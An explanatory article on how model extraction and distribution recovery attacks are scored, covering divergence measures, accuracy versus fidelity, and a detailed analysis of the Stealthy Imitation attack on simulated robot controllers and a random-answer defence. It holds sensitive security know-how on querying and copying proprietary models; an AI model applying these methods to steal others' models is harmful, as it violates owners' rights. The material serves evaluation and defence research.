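# How model extraction and distribution recovery attacks are measured

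## What the attacker recovers and how closeness is scored

In a model extraction attack, or model stealing attack, an attacker tries to copy a machine learning model, the *victim*, by sending it inputs and collecting its outputs. Many companies sell access to their models over the internet but keep the parameters secret, so an attacker can use the victim like any customer but cannot download it. The attacker draws inputs from some *query distribution*, records the victim's output for each, and trains a second model, the *copy*, on these input-output pairs. The output may be a bare label such as "cat", a probability for every possible label, an image, a passage of text or a motor command. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) counts 97 papers with methods for stealing a model's behaviour. Of these, 47 target image classifiers, which assign each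 picture to one of a fixed set of classes.

In a distribution recovery attack, the attacker instead tries to learn what data the victim was trained on or what inputs it receives in use. In practice the two attacks are linked, because the quality of a copy depends on the queries used to train it. If someone queries a chest X-ray classifier with holiday photos, a copy trained on the answers mostly learns how the classifier treats holiday photos. An attacker who wants a good copy may therefore first try to work out what inputs the victim normally receives. Researchers then have two things to measure, the closeness of the recovered distribution to the true one and the quality of the copy, and a good score on one does not guarantee a good score on the other.

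### What there is to recover

"The distribution" can mean at least three different things in this literature.

The distribution an attacker tries to recover can be the *training data distribution*, the source of the victim model's training examples, such as photographs of faces, patient records or web pages. With language models, researchers often count recovered examples rather than compare whole distributions. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) lists the percentage of training examples that an attack recovers separately from measures of functional similarity between the copy and the victim.

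When the target is a controller, such as a neural network that steers a robot, the attacker usually wants to recover the *state distribution*, which describes how often each state comes up while the controller runs. A state is one complete set of sensor readings. The distribution results from the controller interacting with its environment, so it isn't stored in any file. For example, a walking robot spends more of its time upright with a good controller than with a bad one. In *Stealthy Imitation*, Zhuang, Nicolae and Fritz (2024) attack controllers without access to the environment and without knowing the range of valid inputs, so their attacker does not know at the start whether a typical reading for some joint is 0.1 or 100.

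A generative model also has an *output distribution*, the distribution of the images or texts it produces. *Model Extraction and Defenses on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Hu and Pang, 2021) studies image generators trained against a second network that learns to tell real images from generated ones. In theory, this training can make the generator's output distribution identical to the distribution of its training images, but in practice the two still differ. An attacker who sees only generated images can therefore match the victim's output distribution very closely while matching the training distribution less closely.

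All of these scores compare the recovered distribution with *reference data*, which normally only the evaluator has. The researcher running the experiment has the victim's training set, or can run the controller and log the states it visits. Zhuang and Fritz's team, for example, scored their estimates against one million reference states. A real attacker has neither the training set nor such a log, so they cannot compute most of the distances below during an attack or use them to decide when to stop.

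Training a copy produces many intermediate versions, and a fair experiment selects one using only information an attacker could have. Hu and Pang select the version closest to the victim's own output, which an attacker can sample, and then report how far that version is from the victim's training set. They point out that no attacker could select the version closest to the training set itself. A paper that selects that way may be reporting a result that no attacker could have found.

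### Divergences and distances

Write P for the reference distribution and Q for the recovered one, with densities p and q. The measure that turns up most often for controllers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$KL(P\|Q)=\int p(x)\,\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,dx$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares how likely each value is under P and under Q, and averages the logarithm of that ratio, P over Q, across values drawn from P. It is zero only when the distributions are equal, and infinite if P produces values that have zero probability under Q. Gibbs and Su (2002) note in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* that it is not strictly a metric, because swapping P and Q changes the result.

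This asymmetry matters because the two directions measure different errors. KL(P‖Q) is large when the recovered distribution Q gives too little probability to situations that occur under the reference distribution P, which means the attacker made too few queries in those regions. KL(Q‖P) is large when Q puts weight where the reference data rarely go, which means the attacker wasted queries there. Readers need to know the direction of a reported KL value to tell which error it measures.

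Normal distributions make this concrete, since the integral has a closed form. For P with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and Q with mean μ₂ and standard deviation σ₂,

$$KL(P\|Q)=\ln\frac{\sigma_2}{\sigma_1}+\frac{\sigma_1^2+(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{2\sigma_2^2}-\frac12$$

Suppose the reference distribution is N(0,1), with mean 0 and variance 1, and the attacker guesses N(3,1). The logarithmic term is zero, so the KL divergence is (1 + 9)/2 − 1/2 = 4.5. It is the same in both directions because the two variances are equal.

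If the attacker gets the mean right but guesses a standard deviation of 2, KL(P‖Q) is ln 2 + 1/8 − 1/2, about 0.32, while KL(Q‖P) is −ln 2 + 2 − 1/2, about 0.81. The first value stays low because the wide guess covers everything the reference does. The second is higher because about 13% of draws from the guess land more than 3 away from zero, against 0.3% of draws from the reference. If the true distribution were the wide one and the guess the narrow one, the two values would swap.

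KL divergence also adds up over independent dimensions:

$$KL(P_1\times P_2\,\|\,Q_1\times Q_2)=KL(P_1\|Q_1)+KL(P_2\|Q_2)$$

This simplifies proofs but makes papers harder to compare. A guess that is three standard deviations off in each of 17 sensor readings has a total KL divergence of 76.5 and a per-dimension average of 4.5. Zhuang and colleagues report 4.5 for a shift of three standard deviations in every dimension, so their figure must be an average. A total of 4.5 could come from a much closer guess, such as one that is off by only 0.3 standard deviations in each of 100 dimensions. An average can mislead in the other direction, because it can hide a large error in one dimension when the other 99 are accurate.

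Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence removes both the asymmetry and the infinities by comparing each distribution with their even mixture, M = (P + Q)/2:

$$JS(P,Q)=\tfrac12 KL(P\|M)+\tfrac12 KL(Q\|M)$$

If someone flips a fair coin to decide whether to draw a value from P or Q, the JS divergence is the amount of information the value carries about the coin flip. It ranges from zero to ln 2 (about 0.69), where the value always shows how the coin landed.

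The remaining distances differ only in which family of test functions they use. Each is the largest gap, over its family, between a function's average under P and its average under Q, a common form set out in *Fundamentals of Stein's method* (2011).

*Total variation* uses functions that equal 1 on some set A and 0 elsewhere, so it is the largest disagreement about the probability of any event:

$$TV(P,Q)=\sup_A|P(A)-Q(A)|=\tfrac12\int|p(x)-q(x)|\,dx$$

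Total variation distance ranges from 0 to 1. Gibbs and Su warn that some authors leave out the factor of one half and get values up to 2.

*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) uses smooth functions built from a kernel k(x, y), a formula for how similar two points are. The largest gap then has a form that is easy to estimate from samples:

$$MMD^2(P,Q)=E[k(x,x')]+E[k(y,y')]-2E[k(x,y)]$$

Here x and x′ are independent draws from P, and y and y′ are independent draws from Q. The value rises above zero if points resemble others from their own distribution more than points from the other one. The value depends heavily on the kernel, because each point resembles only itself under a very narrow kernel and all points look alike under a very wide one.

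*Optimal transport distance*, also called Wasserstein distance, uses functions that change no faster than the distance between their inputs. An equivalent definition is more intuitive. Treat P as a pile of earth and Q as the hole it has to fill:

$$W(P,Q)=\inf_J E_J[d(X,Y)]$$

The infimum runs over all joint distributions J that pair draws X from P with draws Y from Q, and d is the distance between the two points. The result is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn P into Q. Unlike KL, JS and total variation, it depends on the data's units, so switching a position sensor from metres to centimetres multiplies it by 100 even though the attack hasn't changed.

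The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is optimal transport adapted to pictures. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced it to improve on the Inception Score, an earlier measure that rates generated images without comparing them with real ones. They pass the images through Inception-v3, an existing image classifier, and keep the numbers from one of its last layers as a list of features. They then compute the mean m and covariance C of the features for each set of images, and treat both sets as if they were normal distributions:

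$$FID=\|m_P-m_Q\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(C_P+C_Q-2(C_PC_Q)^{1/2}\right)$$

Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For two normal distributions, the formula gives exactly the squared transport distance, where each movement of mass is weighted by the squared distance it travels. The first term should be squared, though Hu and Pang print it without the square, presumably by mistake. When Heusel's team damaged face photographs with blur, noise, black rectangles and other distortions, FID rose steadily with the amount of damage. One of its known weaknesses is that two sets of images with equal means and covariances score zero, however else they differ.

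The table compares the reference N(0,1) with three possible guesses on each measure. The MMD row uses a Gaussian kernel of width 1, and the last row applies the FID formula to the numbers without an image network.

| Measure | Guess: mean 3, s.d. 1 | Guess: mean 10, s.d. 1 | Guess: mean 0, s.d. 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, reference to guess | 4.5 | 50 | 0.32 |
| KL, guess to reference | 4.5 | 50 | 0.81 |
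| JS divergence | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| Total variation | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| MMD | 0.95 | 1.07 | 0.31 |
| Optimal transport | 3 | 10 | 0.80 |
| Fréchet formula | 9 | 100 | 1 |

JS divergence, total variation and MMD are near their maximum when two distributions barely overlap, so they differ little between a bad guess and a much worse one. An attack that moves its guess from 10 to 3 has come much closer to the target, but total variation only falls from 1.00 to 0.87. KL divergence and optimal transport show the improvement clearly.

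The measures can also disagree about whether two distributions are close. *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (2011) gives two examples. The first is a distribution that puts probability 1/n on the value n and the rest on 0. As n grows, its total variation distance from "always 0" goes to 0, but the transport distance stays at 1 because a mass of 1/n has to move a distance of n. The second is the density 1 + sin(2πnx) on the interval from 0 to 1, compared with the flat distribution. As n grows, the ripples get finer and the transport distance goes to 0, since mass only has to move into the neighbouring trough, but total variation stays at 1/π, about 0.32. Whether rare extreme values or fine ripples matter more depends on the victim, which none of the formulas takes into account.

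### Scoring the copy

Mathematical bounds connect some of these distances to a copy's error, under conditions, but the copy needs measures of its own. For classifiers there are two standard ones. Let f be the victim, g the copy, and let the test set hold N inputs xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbb 1[g(x_i)=y_i]\qquad \text{fidelity}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbb 1[g(x_i)=f(x_i)]$$

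The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Accuracy is the share of inputs that the copy labels correctly. Fidelity is the share on which the copy and the victim give the same label, whether or not it is correct. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend reporting both, along with the victim's accuracy. An accuracy of 85% is excellent for a copy if the victim's is 86%, but poor if the victim's is 99%.

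The distinction goes back to a taxonomy in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019), which starts from the attacker's motive. A thief who wants to stop paying for the service wants correct answers and has no use for the victim model's mistakes. An attacker doing reconnaissance wants a copy to practise on, for instance to find inputs that will fool the victim later, so the copy should reproduce the mistakes too.

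Accuracy and fidelity coincide when the victim model makes no mistakes, but they conflict for real victims, which do make mistakes. *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?': Ask 'Why?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) illustrates this with a scatter of crosses and dots and three lines drawn to separate them. The victim's line puts two crosses and two dots on the wrong side. A second line runs at a slightly different angle but makes the same four mistakes, so it has perfect fidelity. A third line sorts every point correctly, so it disagrees with the victim on those four points.

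A copy cannot have both perfect accuracy and perfect fidelity if the victim makes mistakes. Wherever the copy and the victim agree, both are right or both are wrong, so their accuracies can differ by at most the share of inputs on which they disagree. If the victim is right 90% of the time, a copy with perfect fidelity has an accuracy of 90%, and a copy with perfect accuracy has a fidelity of 90%.

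Two models can be equally accurate and still disagree on many inputs. If each is right 90% of the time, they may agree on every input, or on only 80% if they err on entirely different inputs. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) adds a measure that helps to tell such cases apart, *joint accuracy*, which is the share of inputs that both models label correctly. Fidelity minus joint accuracy is the share of inputs on which the copy reproduces the victim's errors.

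When the victim is very accurate, a copy's accuracy and fidelity are close, since they can differ by at most the victim's error rate. In one experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, the victim labelled 95.75% of a set of small test images correctly. A copy made with 4,000 queries reached 93.29% accuracy and 93.99% fidelity.

Papers define "accuracy" and "fidelity" differently. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) uses "extraction accuracy" for matching the victim's predictions, which most others would call fidelity. Hu and Pang redefine both terms for image generators. They use "accuracy" for the FID between the copy's images and the victim's images, and "fidelity" for the FID between the copy's images and the victim's training images. Lower is better for both.

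Fidelity also depends on the inputs used to measure it. Jagielski's team trained copies of a classifier of clothing images under conditions very favorable to the attacker, with the same training data, starting weights and order of training examples as the victim. The only remaining source of difference was small random variation in the graphics processors' calculations. Copy and victim agreed on 93.7% of ordinary test images, but on only 65.7% of images made of random pixels. Without the shared starting weights and ordering, agreement was 93.4% and 60.2%. So a fidelity of 93% on that task is about as good as retraining gets, but it is weak evidence of fidelity on inputs unlike the test set.

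The limit of fidelity is *functional equivalence*, where g(x) = f(x) for every possible input x. It does not require identical parameters. In a common type of network one can double the weights going into a neuron and halve those coming out of it without changing any output, so queries alone can never reveal which version the victim uses. Functional equivalence implies perfect fidelity on every test set anyone could choose, which makes it the strongest claim a query-based attack can support, and it is very hard to check. Jagielski and colleagues show that deciding whether two neural networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard in general, even for someone who can read all the weights of both. (NP-hard problems are ones for which no efficient general method is known.)

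Evaluators usually have to rely on a sample of inputs. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that exploit model explanations, warns that ordinary test data may never reach some branches of a decision tree, which classifies an input by a sequence of yes-or-no questions. It recommends also measuring fidelity on points spread evenly over the whole input space before claiming functional recovery.

Controllers call for another measure, because a single action is rarely right or wrong by itself. Their designers score them by *return*, the total reward collected over a run, and the natural measure for a copy is the *return ratio*:

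$$\text{return ratio}=\frac{\text{average return of the copy}}{\text{average return of the victim}}$$

A ratio of 1, or 100%, means the copy performs as well as the victim. The ratio is misleading when returns are negative. If the victim averages −150 and the copy −300, the ratio is 2, and the worse controller appears twice as good. Zhuang and colleagues use a shifted version of the ratio for such tasks.

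Return ratio resembles accuracy more than fidelity, since two controllers can collect the same reward through different actions. *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* (2020) therefore reports action similarity as well as reward. In Cart-Pole, a simple simulated task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the copy reached 100% of the victim's reward. The paper also computes the JS divergence between the copy's and victim's action probabilities in each state. For victims trained with the algorithm PPO, it was below 0.05 in 97% of states. The same formula scores recovered distributions, but here it compares the two controllers' actions in a given state, so a small value does not show how often either controller reaches that state.

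## Robot controllers: estimating which states the victim visits

An attacker who can run a controller in its own environment doesn't need to estimate a state distribution, because the controller reaches the relevant states as it runs. In *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, for example, the attacker trained the copy in the same Cart-Pole task that the victim was performing. Many attackers would not have that option. They might reach a controller over a network without knowing what machine it steers, or they might avoid experiments on the machine because these are slow, expensive and easy to notice.

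Zhuang and colleagues designed the Stealthy Imitation attack for this situation. The attacker sends the victim a state, written as a list of numbers, and gets back a list of motor commands, each between −1 and 1. Pixel values always run from 0 to 255, but the attacker doesn't know the valid range of these inputs, so it has to find out which states the victim actually visits before copying the controller.

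In a doctoral dissertation that includes the paper and its appendices, *AI Model Stealing under Realistic Threat Models*, Zhuang (2025) writes that nobody had previously quantified the gap between the estimated and true state distributions in model stealing. There was little earlier work that could have done so. Even a year after the paper, the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) described extraction attacks on controllers trained by trial and error as limited.

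The main experiments use three robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Hopper is a single hopping leg with 11 sensor readings and 3 motor commands. Walker2D, a pair of walking legs, and HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, each have 17 readings and 6 commands. Most of the readings are positions and velocities of body parts.

### How the attacker builds the estimate

The attacker's estimate, S_a, is a diagonal Gaussian, which means each sensor reading has its own normal distribution, independent of the others. For Hopper, it consists of 11 means and 11 standard deviations. Every mean starts at 0 and every standard deviation at 1 because the attacker has no information to support a better initial guess.

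The attacker improves this estimate by relying on a hunch about trained controllers. Training gives the victim complicated behaviour in the states it normally meets. Training never shaped its answers far away from those states, and Zhuang and colleagues expect them to be simpler there and therefore easier to copy. If they are right, the attacker can look for the real states by looking for places where imitation is difficult. Each round has four steps:

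1. The attacker draws states from the current estimate, sends them to the victim and records the answers.
2. The attacker trains the copy to give the same answers.
3. The attacker trains another network, the *reward model*, to tell the victim's answers from the copy's.
4. The attacker weights each state by how easily the reward model recognises the victim's answer, and recomputes the means and standard deviations with those weights.

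Write sᵢ for the value of one reading in the i-th query and rᵢ for the weight of that query. The update for that reading is then

$$\mu'=\frac{\sum_i r_i s_i}{\sum_i r_i}\qquad \sigma'^2=\frac{\sum_i r_i (s_i-\mu')^2}{\sum_i r_i}$$

The weight rᵢ is −log R, where R is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the victim's answer came from the copy. In states where the copy already imitates the victim well, the reward model cannot distinguish their answers, so the weight is low.

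Suppose a round contains only three values of one reading, −1, 0 and 1, and the copy does badly at 1, so the weights are 1, 1 and 4. The new mean is (−1 + 0 + 4)/6 = 0.5, and the standard deviation drops from 0.82 to 0.76. The next round's queries therefore fall closer to 1. A weighted average always lies within the range of values the attacker has already tried, so the estimate can only move gradually towards a distant target, over many rounds.

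Each round takes at least 100,000 queries, and more when the estimate is wide. Before training the reward model, the attacker discards any query the victim answered with a command of exactly −1 or 1, assuming that a controller rarely pushes a motor to its limit in normal operation. After the last round, the attacker picks the best estimate from all the rounds, uses one million reserved queries on it, and trains the final copy from scratch.

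### What the KL score compares

The published score is the KL divergence from the victim's state distribution S_v to the attacker's estimate, D_KL(S_v‖S_a). In this direction, it mainly penalises an attacker whose queries miss states the victim visits.

The researchers calculated the mean and standard deviation of every reading across the one million states they had logged for each victim. The reference distribution is the diagonal Gaussian with those means and standard deviations. Both distributions are therefore diagonal Gaussians, so the closed formula for normal distributions can be applied to each reading separately.

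So the score compares two lists of means and standard deviations, and the million real states are used only to compute one of those lists. Means and standard deviations fully describe a diagonal Gaussian, but the real states don't follow one. In an appendix, Zhuang plots 100,000 states from each robot and finds strong correlations between readings, as well as distributions that aren't bell-shaped. Zhuang reasonably takes this as evidence that the attack copes with complicated inputs, since it worked on these robots. But because the score doesn't measure correlations or the shapes of distributions, a score of zero would not show that the attacker had recovered the state distribution.

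A joint that swings between two positions might read close to −1 half the time and close to 1 the other half, so its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is about 1. An attacker who guesses N(0,1) gets a score of essentially zero, although the guess puts the most queries around 0, where the joint hardly ever is. The score doesn't reflect correlations either. If two readings each follow N(0,1) with a correlation of 0.9, like two joints that bend together, independent draws from N(0,1) again score zero. Yet these draws often combine a high value of one reading with a low value of the other, a posture the robot almost never takes. The divergence from the real pair of readings to these draws is −½ ln(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.83.

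One can say exactly what the score leaves out. For any true distribution with a density, and any diagonal Gaussian estimate,

$$KL(\text{true}\,\|\,S_a)=KL(\text{true}\,\|\,\text{reference})+KL(\text{reference}\,\|\,S_a)$$

This holds because the logarithm of a diagonal Gaussian density depends only on each reading and its square, and the averages of both are the same for the reference as for the real states. The published score is the last term. The term before it is the error that would remain even with the best possible diagonal Gaussian, so it doesn't depend on the attacker.

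The published score therefore drops by the same amount as the full divergence, but by a larger percentage. Hopper's score fell from 2.68 to 0.51, or 81%. If the missing term were 1, the full divergence would have fallen from 3.68 to 1.51, or 59%.

An attacker could also estimate the correlations, but with 17 readings this raises the number of Gaussian parameters from 34 for the diagonal form to 170 for the full one. Zhuang tried the full version and got copies that performed worse and varied more between runs, and attributes this to the extra parameters. The diagonal form is a sensible choice for the attacker, but using it for the reference as well makes the match look closer in the scores than it is.

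The scores also seem to be averages per reading. In further experiments on a simulated Franka Emika Panda robot arm, the usual starting estimate happened to be very close to the truth, so the researchers shifted its means by three standard deviations. They report a score of 4.5 after the shift for all three Panda tasks, although the tasks have 12, 24 and 25 readings and the totals would be 54, 108 and 112.5. This is still an inference, because the dissertation writes the score as an ordinary KL divergence. If the MuJoCo scores are also averages, Hopper's final 0.51 is a total of about 5.6, and HalfCheetah's final 4.74 is a total of about 81.

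### How far the divergence fell

The table gives the average divergence over five runs for different total query budgets, each including the one million queries reserved for the final copy.

| Queries (millions) | Hopper | Walker2D | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.68 | 3.87 | 19.55 |
| 2 | 2.51 | 4.23 | 21.44 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 3.62 | 18.07 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 1.12 | 8.83 |
| 20 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 5.90 |
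| 50 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 4.74 |

With 50 million queries, the divergence fell by 81% for Hopper, 82% for Walker2D and 76% for HalfCheetah. Despite the similar percentages, HalfCheetah's estimate ended further from the reference than Hopper's and Walker2D's had been before the attack, because it started much further away. Its final divergence also varied considerably across the five runs, with a mean of 4.74 and a standard deviation of 2.22.

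A per-reading divergence of about 4.7 is a large error, but it can arise in different ways. An attacker whose estimated means are all about three standard deviations off would get this score, and so would one whose means are perfect but whose standard deviations are 3.6 times too small. The first attacker queries the wrong states, while the second queries the right ones but misses most of the variety. Reporting the errors in the means and standard deviations separately would be more useful here than a single score.

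With a budget of only 2 million queries, the estimates for Walker2D and HalfCheetah ended up further from the reference than the starting guess. Half of that budget was reserved for the final copy, which left at most ten rounds to adjust the estimate. The estimate for Hopper, which had fewer readings and a better starting guess, got no closer to the reference after 10 million queries.

At 100 queries per second, 50 million would take almost six days of uninterrupted access to the controller. Zhuang concedes that reliable imitation still requires many queries.

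### The attacker's substitute for reference data

An attacker cannot compute any of the scores in that table, but still has to decide which round produced the best estimate. Stealthy Imitation uses a proxy based on the same hunch, that the victim is harder to imitate on queries that resemble real states. In every round, the attacker trains a fresh imitator on the victim's answers and measures its average error on answers held back from training, the *validation loss*. The attacker keeps the estimate from the round with the highest loss.

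This reverses the usual practice in machine learning, where a low validation loss is a good sign. But the loss depends on more than the query distribution. An imitator with more training data, or one already trained in earlier rounds, would make smaller errors on any queries. The attacker therefore trains a new imitator from scratch each time, always on queries from the same fixed budget of 100,000.

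To check the proxy, the researchers built 600 artificial query distributions for each MuJoCo robot. They made each one by shifting the mean of every reading in the reference Gaussian up or down by a random amount between 0 and 4 standard deviations. For each distribution, they collected 100,000 of the victim's answers, trained an imitator on them for one pass, and compared the imitator's validation loss with the true divergence.

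Spearman's rank correlation between a query distribution's distance from the real states and the loss was −0.84 for Hopper, −0.78 for Walker2D and −0.81 for HalfCheetah. This measure compares two rankings and equals −1 if the more distant distribution always has the lower loss. With 600 distributions per robot and every p-value below 10⁻¹²⁰, chance is not a plausible explanation. For these victims, at least, imitation gets harder as the queries approach the real states.

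The test is easier than the attacker's actual problem, though, because all 600 distributions had the correct standard deviations, taken from the reference data, and only their means were wrong. A real attacker starts with a standard deviation of 1 for every reading and has to estimate the standard deviations too. The test doesn't show whether the proxy can identify an estimate with the right mean that is ten times too wide, or one that is far too narrow.

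It also reveals little about small errors. Zhuang reports that divergences in the test ranged from roughly 0 to 8. The KL formula gives 8 for a single reading shifted by 4 standard deviations, which also suggests that the scores are per-reading averages. But if each of 11 or 17 readings gets its own random shift, the average will nearly always be around 2.7 and will fall below 1 in at most about one case in a hundred. The attack on Hopper and Walker2D finished at 0.51 and 0.68. The correlations therefore mostly reflect how well bad estimates can be told from worse ones, whereas late in an attack the attacker has to tell a good estimate from a slightly better one.

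The Walker2D results suggest that this is a real weakness. Walker2D's divergence rose slightly, from 0.55 at 20 million queries to 0.68 at 50 million. The attacker replaces the chosen estimate only when the validation loss reaches a new high, so if the budgets are checkpoints of the same runs, some of those new highs must have come with worse estimates. Walker2D also has the weakest of the three correlations. When Zhuang varied the size of the copy's network, choosing by validation loss kept the divergence low for the other two robots, but not reliably for Walker2D.

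### Defeating the proxy with random answers

The proxy works only if the victim's answers to unrealistic queries are easy to imitate, and the victim's owner controls those answers. Zhuang and colleagues therefore propose a defence in which the controller returns a random command, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, whenever a reading in the query is below the smallest or above the largest value seen for that reading during training. They argue against refusing to answer because refusals would reveal where the valid range ends.

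The researchers ran the attack with and without the defence, using 50 million queries each time. The change in divergence is its value at the end of the attack minus its value at the start, so a negative number means the attacker succeeded.

| Robot | Change in divergence, no defence | Change in divergence, with defence | Return ratio, no defence | Return ratio, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
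| Hopper | −83% | +6% | 98% | 0% |
| Walker2D | −83% | +7% | 101% | 7% |
| HalfCheetah | −75% | +9% | 47% | 4% |

With the defence in place, the attacker's final estimate was slightly further from the real states than its uninformed starting guess, and the copies were nearly useless. Zhuang attributes this to randomness making it harder to distinguish one estimate from another. The effect on the attacker may be worse than that, because nobody can predict a random command. An imitator does best by always answering 0, which gives an average error of 1/6 per command under the attack's loss function, however much data it has. Out-of-range queries thus go from the easiest to imitate to possibly the hardest, and an attacker who looks for hard queries may be drawn towards them.

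Having many sensors probably helps the defender too. Suppose a single out-of-range reading triggers a random answer, and each of a robot's 17 readings has a 90% chance of being in range under the attacker's estimate. The estimate treats the readings as independent, so all 17 are in range in only about 17% of queries (0.9¹⁷). Even with a fairly good estimate, the attacker would get random answers to the other 83%.

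Zhuang says that the defence does not reduce the robot's performance for its owner, since valid queries still get correct answers. That is true as long as the robot stays within the range of states it met in training. A robot that stumbles into a new posture, or has a faulty sensor, would get random motor commands when it most needs sensible ones. Anyone using the defence on a physical robot would want to apply it only to queries from outside, not to the robot's own control loop.

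The experiment also assumes that the attacker doesn't know about the defence. The undefended controller always gives the same answer to the same state, so an attacker who noticed that some answers varied could work out which queries were out of range. The defence would then leak the information it was meant to protect. Zhuang anticipates this and suggests replacing an out-of-range query with a point inside the valid range and returning the victim's answer for that point. If the replacement point is fixed, the answers no longer vary, but they may become easy to imitate again, which the original attack relied on.

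## Robot controllers: when a closer state distribution gives a better copy

Finding the right states helps an attacker only if a copy trained on them can do the robot's job. To check this, Zhuang and colleagues ran each finished copy in the victim's environment for eight episodes from random starting positions. They report each copy's return ratio next to the KL divergence for the same attack, so readers can see whether a smaller divergence goes with a better copy.

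### One robot, more queries

For Walker2D, a closer state distribution came with a better copy. With 5 million queries, the divergence was 3.62 and the copy earned 36% of the victim's return. With 10 million, the divergence was 1.12 and the copy earned 97%. Both attacks reserved one million queries for the final copy, and nearly all of the extra 5 million went into improving the estimate of the states. The better estimate is therefore a likelier reason for the jump than extra examples for the copy to learn from.

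After that, return can barely improve. Walker2D's divergence fell further with larger budgets, but the copy was already close to the victim's level. Hopper's copy reached 97% with 5 million queries, when its divergence averaged 0.96 across runs, and nearly halving that divergence later made no visible difference. Eight episodes are too few to interpret a gap of one or two percentage points. These copies can evidently perform well with a fairly rough estimate of the state distribution. If the scores are averages per reading, an attacker who misjudged every mean by 1.5 standard deviations would get a divergence of 1.12.

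Return can also vary widely while the query distribution stays the same. For comparison, Zhuang and colleagues ran three simpler attacks that draw every query from a fixed normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 1, 10 or 100. On Hopper, the attack with a standard deviation of 10 reached a return ratio of 70% with 5 million queries, then fell below 25% with more queries. The attack with a standard deviation of 1 did well with 35 million queries but not consistently at other query budgets. The KL score cannot explain either change, because each attack's divergence is fixed along with its query distribution.

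The researchers give no divergence for these attacks because they don't refine a distribution. That seems a missed opportunity, since the formula works for any normal distribution. The attack with a standard deviation of 1 uses the same distribution as Stealthy Imitation's starting guess, so its divergence on Hopper must be 2.68.

### Different robots

The same divergence can accompany an excellent copy of one controller and a useless copy of another. The table lists both scores for several tasks. Its "total" column multiplies the divergence by the number of sensor readings, assuming that the published figures are averages per reading. HalfCheetah's divergence is calculated from its starting value and the 75% drop in the run that produced the 47% return.

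| Task | Readings | KL divergence | Total | Return ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 5 million queries | 11 | 0.96 | 11 | 97% |
| Walker2D, 5 million | 17 | 3.62 | 62 | 36% |
| Walker2D, 10 million | 17 | 1.12 | 19 | 97% |
| HalfCheetah, 50 million | 17 | about 4.9 | 83 | 47% |
| PandaReach | 12 | about 2.2 | 26 | about 100% |
| PandaSlide | 24 | 1.05 | 25 | about 21% |

HalfCheetah's copy did better than Walker2D's early copy even though its estimate was further from the truth. The contrast is starker for the Panda arm, which moves its gripper to a target point in PandaReach and knocks a puck towards a target in PandaSlide. PandaSlide's estimate was twice as close to the reference by the published score, yet its copy achieved about a fifth of the victim's return, while PandaReach's copy achieved all of it. When the divergence is summed over all the readings, the two estimates are almost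 equally close. This removes the paradox of a better estimate giving a worse copy, but the copies' returns still differ by nearly 80 percentage points.

Zhuang and colleagues explain PandaSlide's result by pointing out that most of the recorded actions don't matter to the task. Once the arm has hit the puck out of reach, nothing the arm does can change the outcome. Suppose an episode has 50 steps and the arm affects the puck in only 5 of them. A copy could match the victim perfectly in the other 45 steps, which is 90% of the data, and still miss the target every time.

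The same imbalance affects the divergence. The reference distribution gives every logged state equal weight, so in PandaSlide it mostly describes moments when the robot's actions don't affect the outcome. An attacker can match it closely and still send few queries about the moment of contact. In PandaReach, by contrast, every movement brings the gripper closer to the target or takes it further away. The victim may also follow a rule little more complex than "move towards the target", which a copy could learn even from unrealistic states.

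This explanation fits the results, but a direct test would give stronger evidence. An evaluator could compute the divergence separately for the states just before and during contact, or measure how much the return drops when the victim takes a random action in each kind of state. Weighting states by that drop would give a score closer to what the attacker cares about, though it would require access to the environment.

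For PandaPickAndPlace, where the arm picks up an object and carries it to a target, the researchers also tried reserving 3 million queries for the final copy instead of one million. The return ratio rose, which suggests that the copy had been short of training examples. But the divergence also fell, from 2.48 to 1.91. The attacker spends the reserve only after settling on an estimate, so a larger reserve cannot by itself have improved that estimate. Something else must have differed between the two runs, and it may account for some of the gain in return. A cleaner test would fix one estimate and train copies on one, two and three million queries from it.

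### Giving the attacker the distribution

Stealthy Imitation changes its estimate of the state distribution and its copy together, so its results cannot fully separate their effects. Zhuang and colleagues therefore ran trials in which they set the query distribution themselves, using the reference data. In one set, they took the true means and standard deviations, added errors to one or the other, and trained copies on the victim's answers. Errors in the means hurt the copies more than errors in the standard deviations, though they describe the method as robust to moderate errors in both.

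KL divergence partly reflects this difference. A guess with the right mean but a spread three times too wide has a divergence of only 0.65, against 4.5 for a mean that is three standard deviations off. A plausible reason why copies follow the same pattern is that widely spread queries still surround the real states, so the copy can interpolate between answers it has seen. When the queries all lie to one side, the copy has to extrapolate, which neural networks do badly. A spread three times too narrow is worse than one three times too wide, with a divergence of 2.90, because most real states then lie outside the region the attacker has queried. A single figure for "error in the spread" would not distinguish between the two.

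Another set of trials compared four sources of queries:

- a diagonal Gaussian with the correct means and standard deviations;
- a full Gaussian, which also has the correct correlations between readings;
- a kernel density estimate, which places a small bump of probability around each recorded state and draws from the result;
- the recorded states themselves.

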